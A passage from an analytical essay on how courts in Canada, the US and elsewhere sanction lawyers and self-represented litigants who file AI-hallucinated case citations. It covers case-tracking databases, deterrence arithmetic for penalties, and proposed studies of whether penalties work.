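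A New Zealand judge would have good reasons not to rely on the decision. It is not a precedent even in New Mexico. Inventing witnesses in an appeal against a life sentence is also more serious than inventing a case in a loan dispute, and the lawyer's failure to tell his client plainly influenced the justices.

Ms Lee's case in Ontario may be more useful to New Zealand because the contempt question there is still open. Ontario's attorney general took over the contempt proceeding, and the Crown argues that she was in contempt as soon as she used the unchecked document, before she told any lies. Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court* quotes the Crown calling her failure to check "indifference akin to recklessness". If the Ontario court agrees, its decision will support the view that someone like Carla, who copied a chatbot's answer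 without looking anything up, can be in contempt. A news search in December 2026 found no report of an outcome.

### People without lawyers

Courts are usually gentler with self-represented litigants than with lawyers. Charlotin's database has 17 entries on self-represented litigants from 9 July to 24 November 2024, and none records a fine or a costs order for the false material. At least four of the 14 entries on lawyers in the same period record a report or referral to a professional body. The sample is small and two years old, and some entries record no outcome, but the pattern is consistent with *Wikeley*, *Jones* and *Chen*.

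The leniency can be hard to justify. In one Wisconsin appeal, the other side pointed out that the cases a litigant had cited did not exist. She replied with eight new ones, four of which also seemed to be fictitious. The court admonished her but still considered her arguments.

In *Kruse v Karlen*, a Missouri appeal court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 because it was frivolous and cited many invented cases. In *Jones v Simploy*, a later unemployment claim, the same court only gave a warning, partly because the state had not had to pay outside lawyers to respond. The court added that litigants should not rely on its "continued magnanimity".

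A Quebec man arguing with his ex-wife over the division of their assets cited four invented cases, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. He filed the argument even though a lawyer had told him the cases did not exist. On 11 August 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered him to pay his ex-wife C$1,000 (The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026)). His conduct would probably be contempt under *Ayinde*. Courts may therefore order a modest payment even for deliberate conduct, probably because that is quicker than a contempt trial.

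In *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, decided in October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for irrelevant AI-generated submissions, a problem that remains even when every citation is real. She described long, aggressive and incomprehensible filings, at least some of which she suspected came from AI. Her response was to limit the time judges spend on such filings rather than fine the people who file them. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, notes that the judge did not identify any particular AI error in that case.

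### What the case counts can show

Charlotin's database listed 1,312 cases worldwide by 29 May 2026. A British collection reached 100 on 28 October, when its author added 13 decisions (Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). In February 2025 he knew of only two or three cases. Searches found no later total for either collection.

Courtready counted seven Canadian decisions in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026, according to InternetUA's *Канадського адвоката оштрафували на $31 000 через вигадані ШІ судові прецеденти* (2026), which credits Law Times. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 148, 70 per cent more than in 2025. The record Canadian costs order rose during 2026 from C$17,550 to the C$31,150 that Mr Mazaheri owes.

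The number of known cases depends on how many people file documents prepared with AI, how many of those documents contain a false citation, and how often someone notices and a judge writes about it. The totals therefore cannot show that penalties don't work. In a hypothetical country, people make 10,000 AI-assisted filings in a year. If 4 per cent contain a false citation and judges report 30 per cent of those, the database gains 120 cases. The next year, penalties halve the error rate to 2 per cent, but filings double to 20,000 and judges report 45 per cent of those with false citations. The database then gains 180 cases, although each filing is half as likely to contain a false citation.

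Higher penalties can even increase the number of false citations reported, because a lawyer who can recover $10,000 for exposing an invented case has more reason to look for one.

The collections also count different things. Charlotin generally leaves out mere allegations, while Matthew Lee includes suspected and disputed AI errors and related false citations. Lee warns that his entries are not necessarily separate judgments. Adding the two totals would also count many British cases twice.

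### Would heavier penalties help?

The best argument for heavier penalties is that a modest fine may not deter lawyers from skipping citation checks. A lawyer on a fixed fee who skips five hours of checks saves $2,000 of time at $400 an hour. If a third of such documents contain a false citation and courts penalise half of those, a $5,000 fine costs the lawyer about $830 on average. The lawyer still gains unless the court also threatens something more valuable, such as a licence or a reputation. Publicly naming lawyers and referring them to a regulator may therefore deter them more than a moderately larger fine would.

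Leniency also has victims, because the people kept waiting while judges look for invented cases include others who cannot afford lawyers.

The opposing argument is that most of the people caught have no lawyer. They account for about 81 per cent of the Canadian decisions and 64 per cent of Matthew Lee's entries, though his category includes unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves. A $5,000 fine might only annoy a law firm but could ruin a tenant. It might also deter people from using a tool that helps them explain their case, without changing the behaviour of those who have never heard of hallucinations. Even Ms Lee, a lawyer for 30 years, told investigators that she had not known about hallucinations.

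These percentages cover everyone who was caught, whether or not they were punished, and judges have so far kept most of the severe penalties for lawyers. The objection is therefore weak against tougher treatment of lawyers, who have a professional duty to check and can bill for the time. It is much stronger against fining a self-represented litigant for a first mistake. For a litigant who repeats the mistake after a clear warning, the increased costs in *O'Driscoll* seem a reasonable response.

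No known study measures whether any of these penalties deter false citations. The before-and-after sampling suggested earlier for a filing declaration could also test the effect of a change in penalties. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent in the share of documents with false citations would require about 435 documents from before the change and 435 from after it. Courts that kept their old penalties would serve as the comparison.

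A second study could follow people after their first false citation and compare those who received a warning with those who had to pay. Because judges give the worst offenders the heaviest penalties, comparing the two groups directly would mislead. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers could instead compare litigants who got a strict judge with those who got a lenient one. If both groups repeated the mistake equally often, fining first-time offenders would be hard to defend. The researchers should also record how many people in each group abandoned their cases, since a litigant who gives up will not file another false citation.
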